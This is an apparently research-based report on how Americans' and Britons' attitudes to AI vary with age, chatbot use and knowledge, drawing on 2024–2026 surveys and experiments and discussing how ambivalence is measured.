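Older people were slightly more positive than younger people with the same level of use, education, gender and politics. A 65-year-old would score about 7 points higher on the scale than a comparable 25-year-old. Compounded over four decades, the odds ratio implies that the 65-year-old's odds of being worried would be about 0.6 times the 25-year-old's. Since 70% of the whole sample were worried, roughly 75% of 25-year-olds and 64% of 65-year-olds would be worried if they were otherwise average. Age made no clear difference to enthusiasm.

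Chatbot use matters far more than age in these results, which could hide the age difference in an ordinary poll. Older people were more positive than younger people with the same level of use. But if the share using chatbots every week were 35 points lower at 65 than at 25, the older group's average score would be about 7 points lower as a result, enough to cancel that difference. If use fell more steeply with age, older people would look more negative in a simple comparison.

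The British sample makes this result less reliable for older people than for younger ones. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online platform whose members volunteer for studies, and matched participants to the population on age, gender and region. But 59% had a degree, 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good, and 93% had used a chatbot. In a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, 58% had used one. A 70-year-old who takes part in online studies is probably more comfortable with AI than most people of that age. Distrust of chatbots may also cause people to use them less, rather than result from low use. If so, holding use constant would remove some of the difference in attitude that the researchers wanted to measure.

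Support for AI regulation rises with age. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each sample matched the country's population on age, gender and education. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Compared with adults aged 18 to 34, those aged 35 to 49 scored 0.18 points higher, those aged 50 to 64 0.45 points higher, and those aged 65 and over 0.60 points higher.

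These estimates control for education, income, occupation, political ideology, trust in government and technology firms, knowledge of AI and how risky people think AI is, but not for use of AI. The 0.60-point difference is a tenth of the scale's range, and close to the 0.66-point difference between highly educated people and the least educated. The estimates pool all seven countries, so the pattern in any one of them could differ. In the United States, Annenberg found that the share who wanted the government to do more did not rise steadily with age, but whether people want more depends on what the government has already done.

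In the seven-country study, Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who saw AI as equally risky, so greater fear is not a good explanation for older people's support for rules. Older people may be more willing to regulate any new technology, but a survey about AI alone cannot test this.

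## Who uses AI most, and whether use goes with less worry

Americans under 30 are the most likely to use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, but people in their thirties and forties are just as likely to use one every day. At any given time, frequent AI users expect less harm from AI than people who never use it. Yet young adults are more pessimistic about AI than the oldest adults, even though they use it far more.

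### How often each age group uses AI

Gottfried and colleagues asked about chatbot use in Pew's February 2026 survey. The figures below are percentages of everyone in each age group.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots, 2024 | 55 | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| Ever use chatbots, 2026 | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Use them daily, 2026 | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| Use them several times a day, 2026 | 21 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
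| Very or extremely confident using them, 2026 | 31 | 23 | 12 | 6 |

The 3-point difference in daily use between the two younger groups could easily be due to chance. Among people who use chatbots, 56% of those aged 30 to 49 use them daily, compared with 47% of those under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over. Daily use is therefore common among Americans under 50, not just those under 30.

The 30-to-49 group caught up quickly, with its share of users rising by 20 points in two years, compared with 11 points among under-30s. The true growth may be somewhat larger, because in 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would count anyone who had tried one once and given up.

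Use in Britain follows a similar pattern. The UK government's science and technology department (DSIT) found in 2025/26 that people aged 16 to 44 were the most likely to use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. Among people aged 85 and over, 8% used it.

How many older people count as AI users depends on how the pollster defines use. In Pew's survey, 77% of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in June and July how often people had "used or interacted with" AI in the past month, only 34% of the same age group answered "never". Some of the others may have been thinking of AI built into products they already used. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of the oldest adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another 14% were not sure whether they did.

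Surveys of everyone over 50 vary in the same way. *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), from AARP, which represents older Americans, reports that 23% of this group had never used AI. The University of Michigan's *Older adults and AI* (2025) reports that 55% had used AI that they spoke or typed to.

### What young and old people use chatbots for

People under 50 are more likely than older people to use chatbots for every purpose Pew asked about. Much of this difference is because more of them use chatbots at all. Dividing each percentage by the share of that age group who ever use chatbots gives a rough comparison among users only.

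| Purpose | All aged 18–29 (%) | All aged 65 and over (%) | Users aged 18–29 (%) | Users aged 65 and over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 54 | 20 | 82 | 87 |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 34 | 5 | 52 | 22 |
| Fun or entertainment | 33 | 7 | 50 | 30 |
| Medical advice | 27 | 11 | 41 | 48 |
| Emotional support or advice | 20 | 2 | 30 | 9 |
| News | 15 | 8 | 23 | 35 |

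Older users are about as likely as young users to search for information or ask for medical advice, and more likely to get news from a chatbot. Young users are more likely to use chatbots to make images and to have fun. The largest relative difference is in emotional support, which about three in ten young users have sought from a chatbot, compared with roughly one in eleven of the oldest users. Use for companionship is much rarer, at 7% of all adults under 30 and 1% of those aged 65 and over.

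Employed adults under 30 are about as likely as those aged 30 to 49 to use chatbots for tasks at work (41% and 43%). The share falls to 29% among those aged 50 to 64 and 18% among older workers.

### Why many older adults do not use chatbots

About half of American adults never use chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don't people use chatbots?*, asked these non-users about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was the most common major reason (60%), followed by concern about how companies would use their personal information (54%) and distrust of chatbots' accuracy (45%). Only 29% gave not knowing how to use chatbots as a major reason, and 3% gave fear that other people would judge them.

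Pew did not publish these reasons by age, but most non-users are older. If each age group makes up its usual share of the adult population, roughly six in ten non-users are 50 or over and about a third are 65 or over. Older and younger non-users could still have different reasons. For example, a retired man may have no use for a chatbot, while a student who refuses to use one at university has probably thought about that choice.

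AARP's survey suggests that unfamiliarity with AI and distrust of it are both common among older adults, although it covers users as well as non-users. Among adults aged 50 and over, 57% said they knew little or very little about AI, 51% considered it insecure or unsafe, and 39% did not trust it to give accurate information or perform tasks reliably. Just over half felt confident they could learn new technology. In the University of Michigan poll, 81% of the same age group wanted to learn more about AI's risks and 58% about its benefits.

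Two-thirds of non-users told Pew they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to. Another 21% said they were at least somewhat likely to start. If all of them did, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%.

### What heavy users, light users and non-users expect from AI

Annenberg groups respondents by how often they used AI in the past month. Heavy users used it many times or almost every day, light users used it once to a few times, and non-users did not use it. The table shows the percentages who expected AI to have a negative or positive impact on the United States over the next ten years.

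| Expected impact | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, June–July 2026 | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Of which very negative | 34 | 21 | 13 |
| Positive, June–July 2026 | 9 | 14 | 29 |
| Negative, February–March 2026 | 46 | 47 | 34 |
| Positive, February–March 2026 | 11 | 15 | 23 |

In the summer, non-users were 25 percentage points more likely than heavy users to expect harm (with a margin of error of about 10 points). In the spring, the difference was only 12 points, and non-users were no more negative than light users, but 23% of non-users were unsure. Among people who gave a forecast in the spring, 60% of non-users, 51% of light users and 36% of heavy users expected harm, and the three groups ranked in the same order in the summer.

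Heavy users are less negative than other people, but they are not particularly enthusiastic. In the summer, 29% of them expected a positive impact, 29% expected a negative one, and 37% expected equal amounts of each.

Heavy users' more favourable view is also limited to certain subjects. In the spring, 27% of non-users and 10% of heavy users expected AI to harm medical research. In the summer, 49% and 31% expected it to harm education. But the two groups were about equally negative about personal privacy (68% of non-users and 69% of heavy users) and employment (58% and 57%), and they differed by only 2 points on mental health.

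Other researchers have found that people who use AI are more likely to see its benefits, particularly in medicine. *Acceptance of Medical AI and the Effect of ChatGPT* (Sobolev and Sleboda, 2025) reports that only about one in seven adults in an American panel trusted AI to diagnose illness as well as a human expert. Panel members who had used or already knew of systems like ChatGPT trusted medical AI more.

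Knowing about AI may affect attitudes differently from using it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Young adults have heard more about AI than the oldest adults and also use it more.

### How much of the age gap use can explain

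The Annenberg figures can be used to estimate what share of each age group would expect harm if attitudes depended only on use. The calculation assumes that, at every age, 54% of non-users, 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users expect harm. It then weights each percentage by the share of the age group in that category.

Among adults under 30 in the summer survey, 15% were non-users, 48% were light users and 37% were heavy users. The predicted share expecting a negative impact is therefore:

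0.15 × 54 + 0.48 × 40 + 0.37 × 29 = 8.10 + 19.20 + 10.73 ≈ 38%

Among those aged 65 and over, 34% were non-users, 45% were light users and 21% were heavy users:

0.34 × 54 + 0.45 × 40 + 0.21 × 29 = 18.36 + 18.00 + 6.09 ≈ 42%

| Age group | Non-users (%) | Light users (%) | Heavy users (%) | Predicted negative (%) | Observed negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 15 | 48 | 37 | 38 | 47 |
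| 30–49 | 16 | 38 | 46 | 37 | 42 |
| 50–64 | 21 | 51 | 29 | 40 | 40 |
| 65 and over | 34 | 45 | 21 | 42 | 30 |

The oldest adults are 17 points less negative about AI than the youngest. From differences in use alone, we would expect them to be about 4 points more negative, so those differences hide part of the age gap instead of causing it. If young and old people used AI equally, and nothing else about them changed, the gap would be about 21 points.

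The prediction misses by too much for small errors in measuring use to explain the gap. For use alone to produce the 47% observed among under-30s, about half of them would have to be non-users and the rest light users. For use alone to produce the 30% observed among the oldest adults, about nine in ten of them would have to be heavy users.

The same calculation for the spring survey predicts 41% among the youngest adults and 43% among the oldest, but the observed figures were 53% and 32%. The masking effect in that survey is only 1 or 2 points, so its size is much less certain than its direction.

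The estimate is also rough because Annenberg does not publish attitudes by age within each usage group, and the numbers would be too small to be reliable. Only about 30 of its 213 respondents under 30 were non-users, and only about 60 of its 289 respondents aged 65 and over were heavy users. The three usage categories are also coarse, so someone who asks a chatbot a dozen questions a month may be in the same group as someone who works with one all day.

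The calculation may also understate how much use matters. Non-users are older than average, and older people are less negative, which lowers the overall figure for non-users. Among people of the same age, the difference between non-users and heavy users could therefore be larger than 25 points, which would also make the masking effect larger. Older people were also slightly less negative in Enock and Margetts's British regression, which avoids this problem by holding use constant.

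### Three explanations for the link between use and attitude

People who use AI may be less negative about it because using it reassures them, which researchers call an exposure effect. A woman who expected a chatbot to be sinister or useless, for example, might change her mind after it helped her with a letter. Alternatively, people who are less worried may be more willing to use AI, which is a selection effect. A third factor could also produce both the use and the less negative attitude. Someone who enjoys new technology may try chatbots early and expect good things from them, without either causing the other.

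Researchers can test each explanation for the link between AI use and lower worry. If use reassures people, those randomly assigned to use AI should become less worried than those told not to use it. If worry deters people from using AI, those who are less worried beforehand should be more likely to start. If another trait affects both use and worry, the link should disappear among people who are alike in that trait. The explanations can all be partly true.

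If using AI reassures people, the 21-point gap at equal use means young adults would be even more pessimistic without it. If worry instead deters people from using AI, comparing people at equal levels of use exaggerates the age gap, and the original 17-point gap is the better figure. An older man may not use AI because he has no interest in it, but a 20-year-old whose friends all use it probably needs a stronger reason to abstain, such as worry. Young non-users would then be more worried than old non-users even if young and old people in general were equally worried.

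### Evidence that worry deters people from using AI

Non-users' own reasons are direct evidence that some people avoid AI because they are worried about it. Nearly eight in ten told Pew that concern about their personal information was at least a minor reason for not using chatbots. But people do not always know why they avoid something, and 83% of non-users also said they were not interested. Someone with no interest in chatbots may agree that privacy is a concern when a pollster suggests it.

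In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) studied about 9,200 responses to British government surveys from 2023 and 2024. They gave each person a score for concern about AI's effects on mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs. They then trained separate statistical models for men and women in three age groups to predict who used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes.

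Concern was the most important predictor of AI use among men and women aged 36 to 50 and among women over 50. It ranked second among women aged 18 to 35 but fifth among young men, whose use seems to have depended much less on whether they were worried. The reasons for using AI may therefore outweigh concerns more often for young people than for older people, at least among men.

The models were only moderately accurate, scoring between 0.61 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. They also could not show whether lower concern led people to use AI or using AI made them less concerned, because the government surveyed different people each year and asked about use and concern at the same time.

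There is less evidence on whether some other trait leads people both to use AI more and to worry about it less. In Enock and Margetts's survey, weekly users were much less likely to be worried than other people of the same age, gender, education and politics, so those four traits cannot explain most of the link. But the researchers did not control for how much people liked new technology in general, which is the most obvious other explanation.

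### Experiments that assigned people to use ChatGPT

Random assignment is the best test of whether using AI reassures people, because users and non-users should otherwise be alike. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an online experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. The participants improved an angry email about a dispute at work, judged two essays on universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for these tasks and told the other 537 not to. All the participants then said whether they agreed with several statements about AI.

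| Statement | Agreed, without ChatGPT (%) | Agreed, with ChatGPT (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8 | 38.6 | −10.2 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6 | 58.3 | −8.3 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7 | 70.5 | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9 | 56.4 | +7.5 |
| My job is likely to be replaced by AI or other technology | 19.1 | 16.4 | −2.7 |

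The first four differences are larger than chance would normally produce, but the difference on jobs is not. Using AI therefore seems to reassure people about AI in general, and at least part of the link between use and attitude comes from use changing attitudes. The fall in the share who saw a threat to humanity is surprising, because editing an email provides no information about whether advanced AI could endanger people. Participants' answers may have reflected warmer feelings towards AI in general.

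The experiment probably understates the effect on complete beginners, because even the people who worked without ChatGPT already had an account. But participants answered immediately after the tasks, and the effect may have faded within days. The sample was two-thirds male, and nearly eight in ten had a degree.

AI has also changed since 2023. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that ChatGPT was new then and not yet deeply integrated into workplaces. Three short tasks are a poor guide to the effect of using AI every day for years, as many young adults now have.

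Two other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people do with AI and what they are asked afterwards. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) gave participants three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT in a laboratory. The sessions increased participants' acceptance of AI, especially when they had some guidance in exploring what ChatGPT could do rather than using it for practical tasks. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) found that a first conversation changed people's feelings about the chatbot itself but not their hopes for AI's effect on society. This makes it less likely that the broad change in attitudes that Haslberger and colleagues found would appear everywhere.

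### Whether the effect of use differs by age

If using AI reassured older people but alarmed younger ones, use could help explain young adults' pessimism. The usage-mix calculation would not show this, because it applies the same effect of use to every age group.

Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether chatbots helped or hurt their own creativity. Similar shares of young and old users said chatbots helped, at about 38% of those under 30 and 43% of those aged 65 and over. But about 30% of the younger group said chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with about 9% of the older group. This could be because young people use chatbots more or for different things, or because they value or exercise their creativity more.

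Haslberger and colleagues tested whether using AI changed attitudes to it differently by age, and found no difference. The estimated effect on seeing AI as a threat to humanity was 2.5 points larger among people over 45 than among younger people. But the margin of error on that difference was about 15 points, so a large difference in either direction remains possible. The experiment also included only working-age people, and the middle-aged people who had a ChatGPT account in mid-2023 were probably unusually keen on technology.

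Longer studies have found changes that a simple exposure effect would not predict. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* reports that, in a Danish survey, people undecided about AI in healthcare were more likely to come to see benefits if they had tried ChatGPT, although overall opinion became more cautious. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that 114 people followed for over a year said they had come to depend more on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes both weakened. Neither study randomly assigned people to use AI, so other events could have caused the changes.

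National trends also show that AI use can rise without greater acceptance. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found that the Swiss public became less accepting of AI after ChatGPT's release. In the United States, the share of under-30s who use chatbots rose by 11 points between 2024 and 2026, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 16.

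These trends do not rule out that using AI reassures people. Even if all the new young users had become heavy users, and this had made each of them 25 points less likely to expect harm, pessimism among under-30s would have fallen by less than 3 points (0.11 × 25). Any other cause of growing pessimism could easily have outweighed that.

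## What ambivalence is, and whether young people show more of it

People are ambivalent about AI when they have both positive and negative feelings about it, whether or not they use it. Young Americans use AI more than the oldest adults do and expect more harm from it, but this doesn't necessarily make them ambivalent. A student may simply dislike a chatbot and use it because she needs it for her coursework. American surveys from 2026 do not show that young adults are more ambivalent than most older adults. Only people in their eighties and nineties seem less ambivalent than young adults, mainly because few of them are excited about AI.

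### How ambivalence differs from indifference, uncertainty and disagreement

People are ambivalent about AI if they hold strong positive and strong negative evaluations of it at the same time. The same person must hold both (Riketta, 2000, *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*). For example, a nurse is ambivalent if she expects AI to find cancers earlier but also to expose her patients' records.

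Someone who is indifferent has only weak evaluations, or none. Someone who is uncertain does not know what to think, often because they have too little information. Most of the older Americans who answer "not sure" about AI's effect on society seem to be uncertain in this sense. Uncertainty and ambivalence can overlap, though. Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, point out that people who know only one good thing about something may suspect there is bad news they have not heard.

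A divided group can also look ambivalent even when none of its members are. If half of a class loves AI and the other half fears it, the average opinion is mixed even though every student has a clear view.

Many questionnaires cannot separate these cases because they place people on a single line from unfavourable to favourable, with neutral in the middle. Priester and Petty give the example of Hamlet, who both longs for death and dreads it. He might mark the middle of such a line, as would someone who had never thought about death. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, a review of questionnaires that measure attitudes to AI, describes this single-line approach as prominent.

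### How psychologists calculate ambivalence

To measure ambivalence, researchers first ask people to rate their positive feelings while ignoring the negative ones, and then to do the reverse. They combine the two ratings in a formula. A common choice is the Griffin index, which the psychologists Thompson, Zanna and Griffin published in 1995:

Ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of the person's positive evaluation and N is the strength of the negative one. The formula takes the average of the two and subtracts the difference between them, regardless of which is larger. The score is therefore highest when both evaluations are strong and about equal.

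*An Examination of Whether Mindfulness Can Predict the Relationship* (Weng and DeMarree, 2019) used the index with ratings from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("extremely"). On that scale, three imaginary respondents would score as follows.

| Respondent | P | N | Average of P and N | Gap between P and N | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with strong hopes and strong fears | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
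| Shopkeeper with slight hopes and slight fears | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Illustrator with strong fears and no hopes | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |

The student has the highest possible score and the illustrator has the lowest. Someone with no feelings about AI would score 0, which is higher than the illustrator's score, so a middling score can mean indifference.

Researchers have to calculate the index for each person before averaging. In their first study, Weng and DeMarree asked 113 American students to rate topics such as nuclear power, broccoli and Donald Trump. The average positive rating was 1.68 and the average negative rating was 0.89. The formula gives about 0.5 for those two averages, but the average of the individual scores was −0.28. The students mostly had one-sided views, which partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged favourable and unfavourable ratings separately. A pollster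 who publishes only the average hope and average fear of each age group would exaggerate ambivalence in the same way.

Other formulas can rank people differently. Suppose a woman and a man both rate their excitement about AI at 2 out of 10, but she rates her concern at 5 and he rates his at 2. Kaplan's 1972 formula depends only on the weaker of the two feelings, so it gives them the same score. The Griffin index gives the man the higher score because his feelings are more evenly matched. A third formula multiplies the two ratings and gives the woman the higher score, 10 to his 4.

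The choice of formula can affect how age groups compare. Young adults are about twice as likely as the oldest adults to expect a very negative impact from AI. If both groups were equally excited about AI, the multiplying formula would tend to make the young look more ambivalent and the Griffin index less ambivalent. The multiplying formula has the weakest support, because Riketta found that its scores matched people's own reports of mixed feelings less closely than scores from the other formulas did.

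*Ambivalence versus Valence* argues that ambivalence is also hard to measure when most people lean the same way. Most Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, so excitement is usually the weaker feeling. When it is, the Griffin index simplifies to (3P − N)/2, and a point of excitement changes the score three times as much as a point of concern. An age group could therefore score as more ambivalent simply because it was more excited. Researchers who compare age groups should report excitement and concern separately as well as the index.

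### Conflict that people feel

A person can score high on the index without feeling torn. Psychologists call the conflict calculated by such an index "objective ambivalence" and the conflict people report feeling "subjective ambivalence".

Priester and Petty compared calculated ambivalence with felt ambivalence in 323 psychology students. The students rated their positive and negative reactions to six or seven subjects, including legalised abortion, their own mothers and neutral-toned wall paint. About half an hour before or after, they rated how conflicted, indecisive and mixed they felt about each. Felt conflict had a correlation of 0.44 with the Griffin index and 0.41 with Kaplan's formula, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin had earlier found correlations of 0.40 and 0.32.

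The match was closer in Riketta's experiment, at 0.62 for the Griffin index. He described an invented person to 100 German students in four words, such as "honest" and "vengeful", and immediately asked for their reactions. The students had just read the good and bad points together, which may explain the closer match. Weng and DeMarree note that people feel more conflict when good and bad reactions come to mind together. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot at work and worries about AI while watching the news may rarely notice the contradiction.

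People can also feel conflicted without having opposing evaluations. Priester and Petty found that, among students with no opposing reaction to a subject, those with a weaker main reaction felt slightly more conflicted. A pollster who asked only "do you have mixed feelings about AI?" would therefore count some people as ambivalent who are merely unsure.

Ambivalent attitudes usually predict behaviour less well than one-sided ones and are easier to change. Weng and DeMarree attribute many of these effects mainly to felt conflict. *Robocalypse?*, a study of attitudes to robots, also associates ambivalence with bad feelings and delayed choices.

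### What Pew's middle answer can show

Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", does not distinguish strong mixed feelings from weak ones. In the table, the student's hopes and fears are as strong as possible and the shopkeeper's are slight, but both would choose this answer.

The middle answer also misses some people with strong mixed feelings. A teacher who rated her excitement at 2 and her concern at 3 would have an index of 1.5, higher than the shopkeeper's, but she would tell Pew that she was more concerned than excited. The share who say "equally" could therefore be higher or lower than the share who are ambivalent.

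Young adults do not stand out on this rough measure. The table shows the percentage of each age group who chose the middle answer or gave no answer, calculated from the Pew Research Center's figures for the other two answers. Only about 1% or 2% of all adults gave no answer.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| 2022 | 52 | 48 | 43 | 45 |
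| 2023 | 41 | 39 | 34 | 35 |
| 2024 | 42 | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| 2025 | 39 | 37 | 41 | 40 |
| 2026 | 34 | 37 | 45 | 37 |

In 2026, about a third of adults under 30 were in the middle, no more than among those aged 65 and over and 10 points fewer than in 2021. From 2022 to 2024, the youngest group had the largest share in the middle, 5 to 9 points more than either of the two groups aged 50 and over, so the description of young Americans as unusually torn may have been more accurate then. By 2026, the largest share was among people aged 50 to 64. It was 11 points higher than among under-30s, a gap too large to be chance.

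A question about AI's impact gave a similar result. In its summer survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 34% of adults under 30 expected AI to do equal amounts of good and harm to the country, compared with 39% of those aged 50 to 64 and 37% of those aged 65 and over. Answers varied more with use than with age. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 22% expected equal amounts, compared with 39% of light users and 37% of heavy users. Non-users were more often unsure, but this explains only part of the difference.

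The same caution applies outside the United States, where under-35s in the median country are more likely than older people to choose the middle answer.

### Excitement and concern by generation

The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 is more informative because it asked about excitement and concern separately. The pollsters published the answers by generation but not the share of people who were both excited and concerned, though the published figures set limits on that share.

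Among Gen Z adults, 35% were very or somewhat excited and 78% were very or somewhat concerned. These add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have been both. At most 35% can have been both, because only 35% were excited. The table repeats the calculation for each generation.

| Generation (birth years) | Excited (%) | Concerned (%) | Both: minimum (%) | Both: maximum (%) | Very excited (%) | Very concerned (%) |
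|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (1997–2008) | 35 | 78 | 13 | 35 | 4 | 35 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 41 | 81 | 22 | 41 | 12 | 39 |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 36 | 79 | 15 | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 34 | 82 | 16 | 34 | 5 | 39 |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 20 | 72 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 31 |

Gen Z, Gen X and Boomers were about equally likely to be excited, and about equally likely to be concerned. Millennials were somewhat more likely to be excited, but their 6-point lead over Gen Z could be due to chance.

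Only the Silent Generation, who were in their eighties and nineties, look different. The share who were excited was at least 14 points lower than in any other generation. This is probably a real difference, although the poll can't have included many people of that age. The ranges for the share who were both excited and concerned are weaker evidence, because the Silent Generation's range of 0% to 20% overlaps with most of the others. For example, the share could have been 18% in both Gen Z and the Silent Generation. Quinnipiac asked every respondent both questions, so it could replace these ranges with exact figures by publishing how many people gave each combination of answers.

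The limits are much tighter if ambivalence means strong feelings on both sides. Only 4% of Gen Z were very excited, so at most 4% can have been both very excited and very concerned. The maximum was 12% for Millennials and about 5% for each older generation. So the claim that young people are both very worried and very enthusiastic about AI is false for nearly all of Gen Z. Mild excitement alongside concern is more common.

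Knowledge of AI seems to explain why the oldest generation differs. Among people who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, 44% were excited. The share was 37% among those who knew "just some" and 12% among those who knew hardly anything. Half of the Silent Generation knew hardly anything about AI, compared with 10% of Gen Z. If excitement depended only on knowledge, the expected shares would be:

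Gen Z: 0.22 × 44 + 0.42 × 44 + 0.26 × 37 + 0.10 × 12 ≈ 39%

Silent Generation: 0.03 × 44 + 0.08 × 44 + 0.38 × 37 + 0.50 × 12 ≈ 25%

The predicted gap is 14 points and the actual gap was 15, so differences in knowledge could account for nearly all of the actual gap. But people rated their own knowledge, and being excited about AI may have led some of them to learn more about it.

Concern varied less with knowledge, from 70% among people who knew hardly anything about AI to about 80% among the rest. As a result, at least 23% of those who knew a great deal were both excited and concerned, compared with at most 12% of those who knew hardly anything. Mixed feelings about AI seem to depend more on knowing about it than on being young.

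In a survey that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults tick as many feelings as they liked from a list. Among under-30s, 22% ticked "excited" and 39% ticked "concerned", compared with 5% and 53% of people aged 65 and over. At most 22% of the youngest group can therefore have ticked both, and at most 5% of the oldest. Under-30s were not unusually likely to be indifferent, at 11%, compared with 16% of those aged 30 to 44 and 9% of both older groups.

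Here the whole 65-and-over group looks less excited than the young, but Quinnipiac's Boomers did not. The question format may be part of the reason, because someone who is mildly excited can say so when an interviewer asks directly, but may not tick "excited" on a list that also offers "cautious" and "curious".

### Whether young people are highly optimistic

The best evidence of optimism among young adults comes from YouGov's May 2026 poll for *The Economist*. In that poll, 45% of adults under 30 thought AI was somewhat or very likely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of those aged 45 and over. Young adults were also the most likely to feel optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, at 33%, compared with 19% of people aged 45 to 64.

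The gap on shared gains is probably too large to be chance. The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 9–11 May had 1,549 respondents, which would put the margin of error for the under-30s at about 8 points. Still, most adults under 30 thought gains for everyone were unlikely, and in every age group far more people were pessimistic than optimistic about the long term.

In the same poll, 60% of under-30s were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs that they or their families depend on. Together with the 45% who expected gains for everyone, that adds up to 105%, so at least 5% of young adults must have held both views, and the true share could be much higher. The two views are compatible, since a technology can make a country richer after putting many people out of work.

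YouGov's spring survey also found that 17% of under-30s expected AI to have a very positive effect on their own lives, compared with 3% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults were more likely to trust AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions (38% against 11%).

Surveys of randomly chosen people show less optimism. In Pew's June survey, only 11% of adults under 30 were more excited than concerned. Annenberg's summer survey found that 4% of them expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country, half the share among the oldest adults. In Annenberg's spring survey, 45% expected AI to harm the economy. A few months later, the same share of YouGov's young respondents thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone.

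The YouGov and Annenberg results may differ partly because YouGov surveyed volunteers. YouGov also asked whether a particular benefit was likely, while Annenberg asked for an overall verdict. Someone could think it "somewhat likely" that the gains from AI will be shared and still expect AI to be harmful over the decade. Young adults may be more hopeful than older people about some specific benefits, but few of them are highly optimistic.

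Some of young people's apparent mixed feelings are disagreements between them. Young adults are more likely than the oldest to have strong opinions about AI, which is almost the opposite of being ambivalent. In YouGov's spring survey, 13% of under-30s expected AI's effect on society to be very positive and 23% expected it to be very negative, so more than a third held one of the two extreme views. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 4% and 17%, or about a fifth in total. Annenberg's summer totals are similar (34% of the youngest group and 22% of the oldest), but nearly all of its young respondents with extreme views were pessimists.

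### Studies that measure mixed feelings in individuals

A few researchers have looked for ambivalence about AI in individuals. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) used data from a nationally representative sample of 2,700 Americans who rated AI's risks and benefits separately. They grouped people with similar patterns of answers, using a statistical method called latent class analysis.

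| Group | Views of AI | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Risks outweigh benefits | 33.3 |
| Ambivalent | High risks and high benefits | 28.5 |
| Tepid | Slightly more benefits than risks | 24.0 |
| Ambiguous | Moderate risks and moderate benefits | 7.5 |
| Indifferent | Low risks and low benefits | 6.6 |

The ambivalent, ambiguous and indifferent groups made up about 43% of the sample, and all three would probably have given Pew's middle answer. About two-thirds of the people in these groups were ambivalent in the strict sense. If that proportion still held, most people who give Pew's middle answer would have strong mixed feelings. But the survey dates from 2020, before chatbots became popular, and opinion has changed a lot since.

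*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) gives these percentages and reports that the five groups differed little in their demographic make-up. This finding is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether ambivalence about AI varies with age, and it suggests that in 2020 the variation was small.

Researchers find more ambivalence when they count milder views of AI's benefits and risks. In an earlier American survey described in *Public Attitudes on AI* (2025), 65% thought AI at least somewhat beneficial for democratic society and 76% thought it at least somewhat risky. At least 41% must therefore have thought it both, well above the 28.5% whom Bao and colleagues classed as ambivalent.

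Misleading labels make Rafe and colleagues' analysis seem to show more ambivalence among the young. They sorted 5,255 people from Pew's August 2024 survey into four groups and called the smallest, with 10.6% of the sample, "AI Ambivalent". Compared with people aged 30 to 49, those aged 65 and over had about half the odds of being in this group. Adults under 30 had slightly higher odds than the 30 to 49 group, though that difference could be due to chance.

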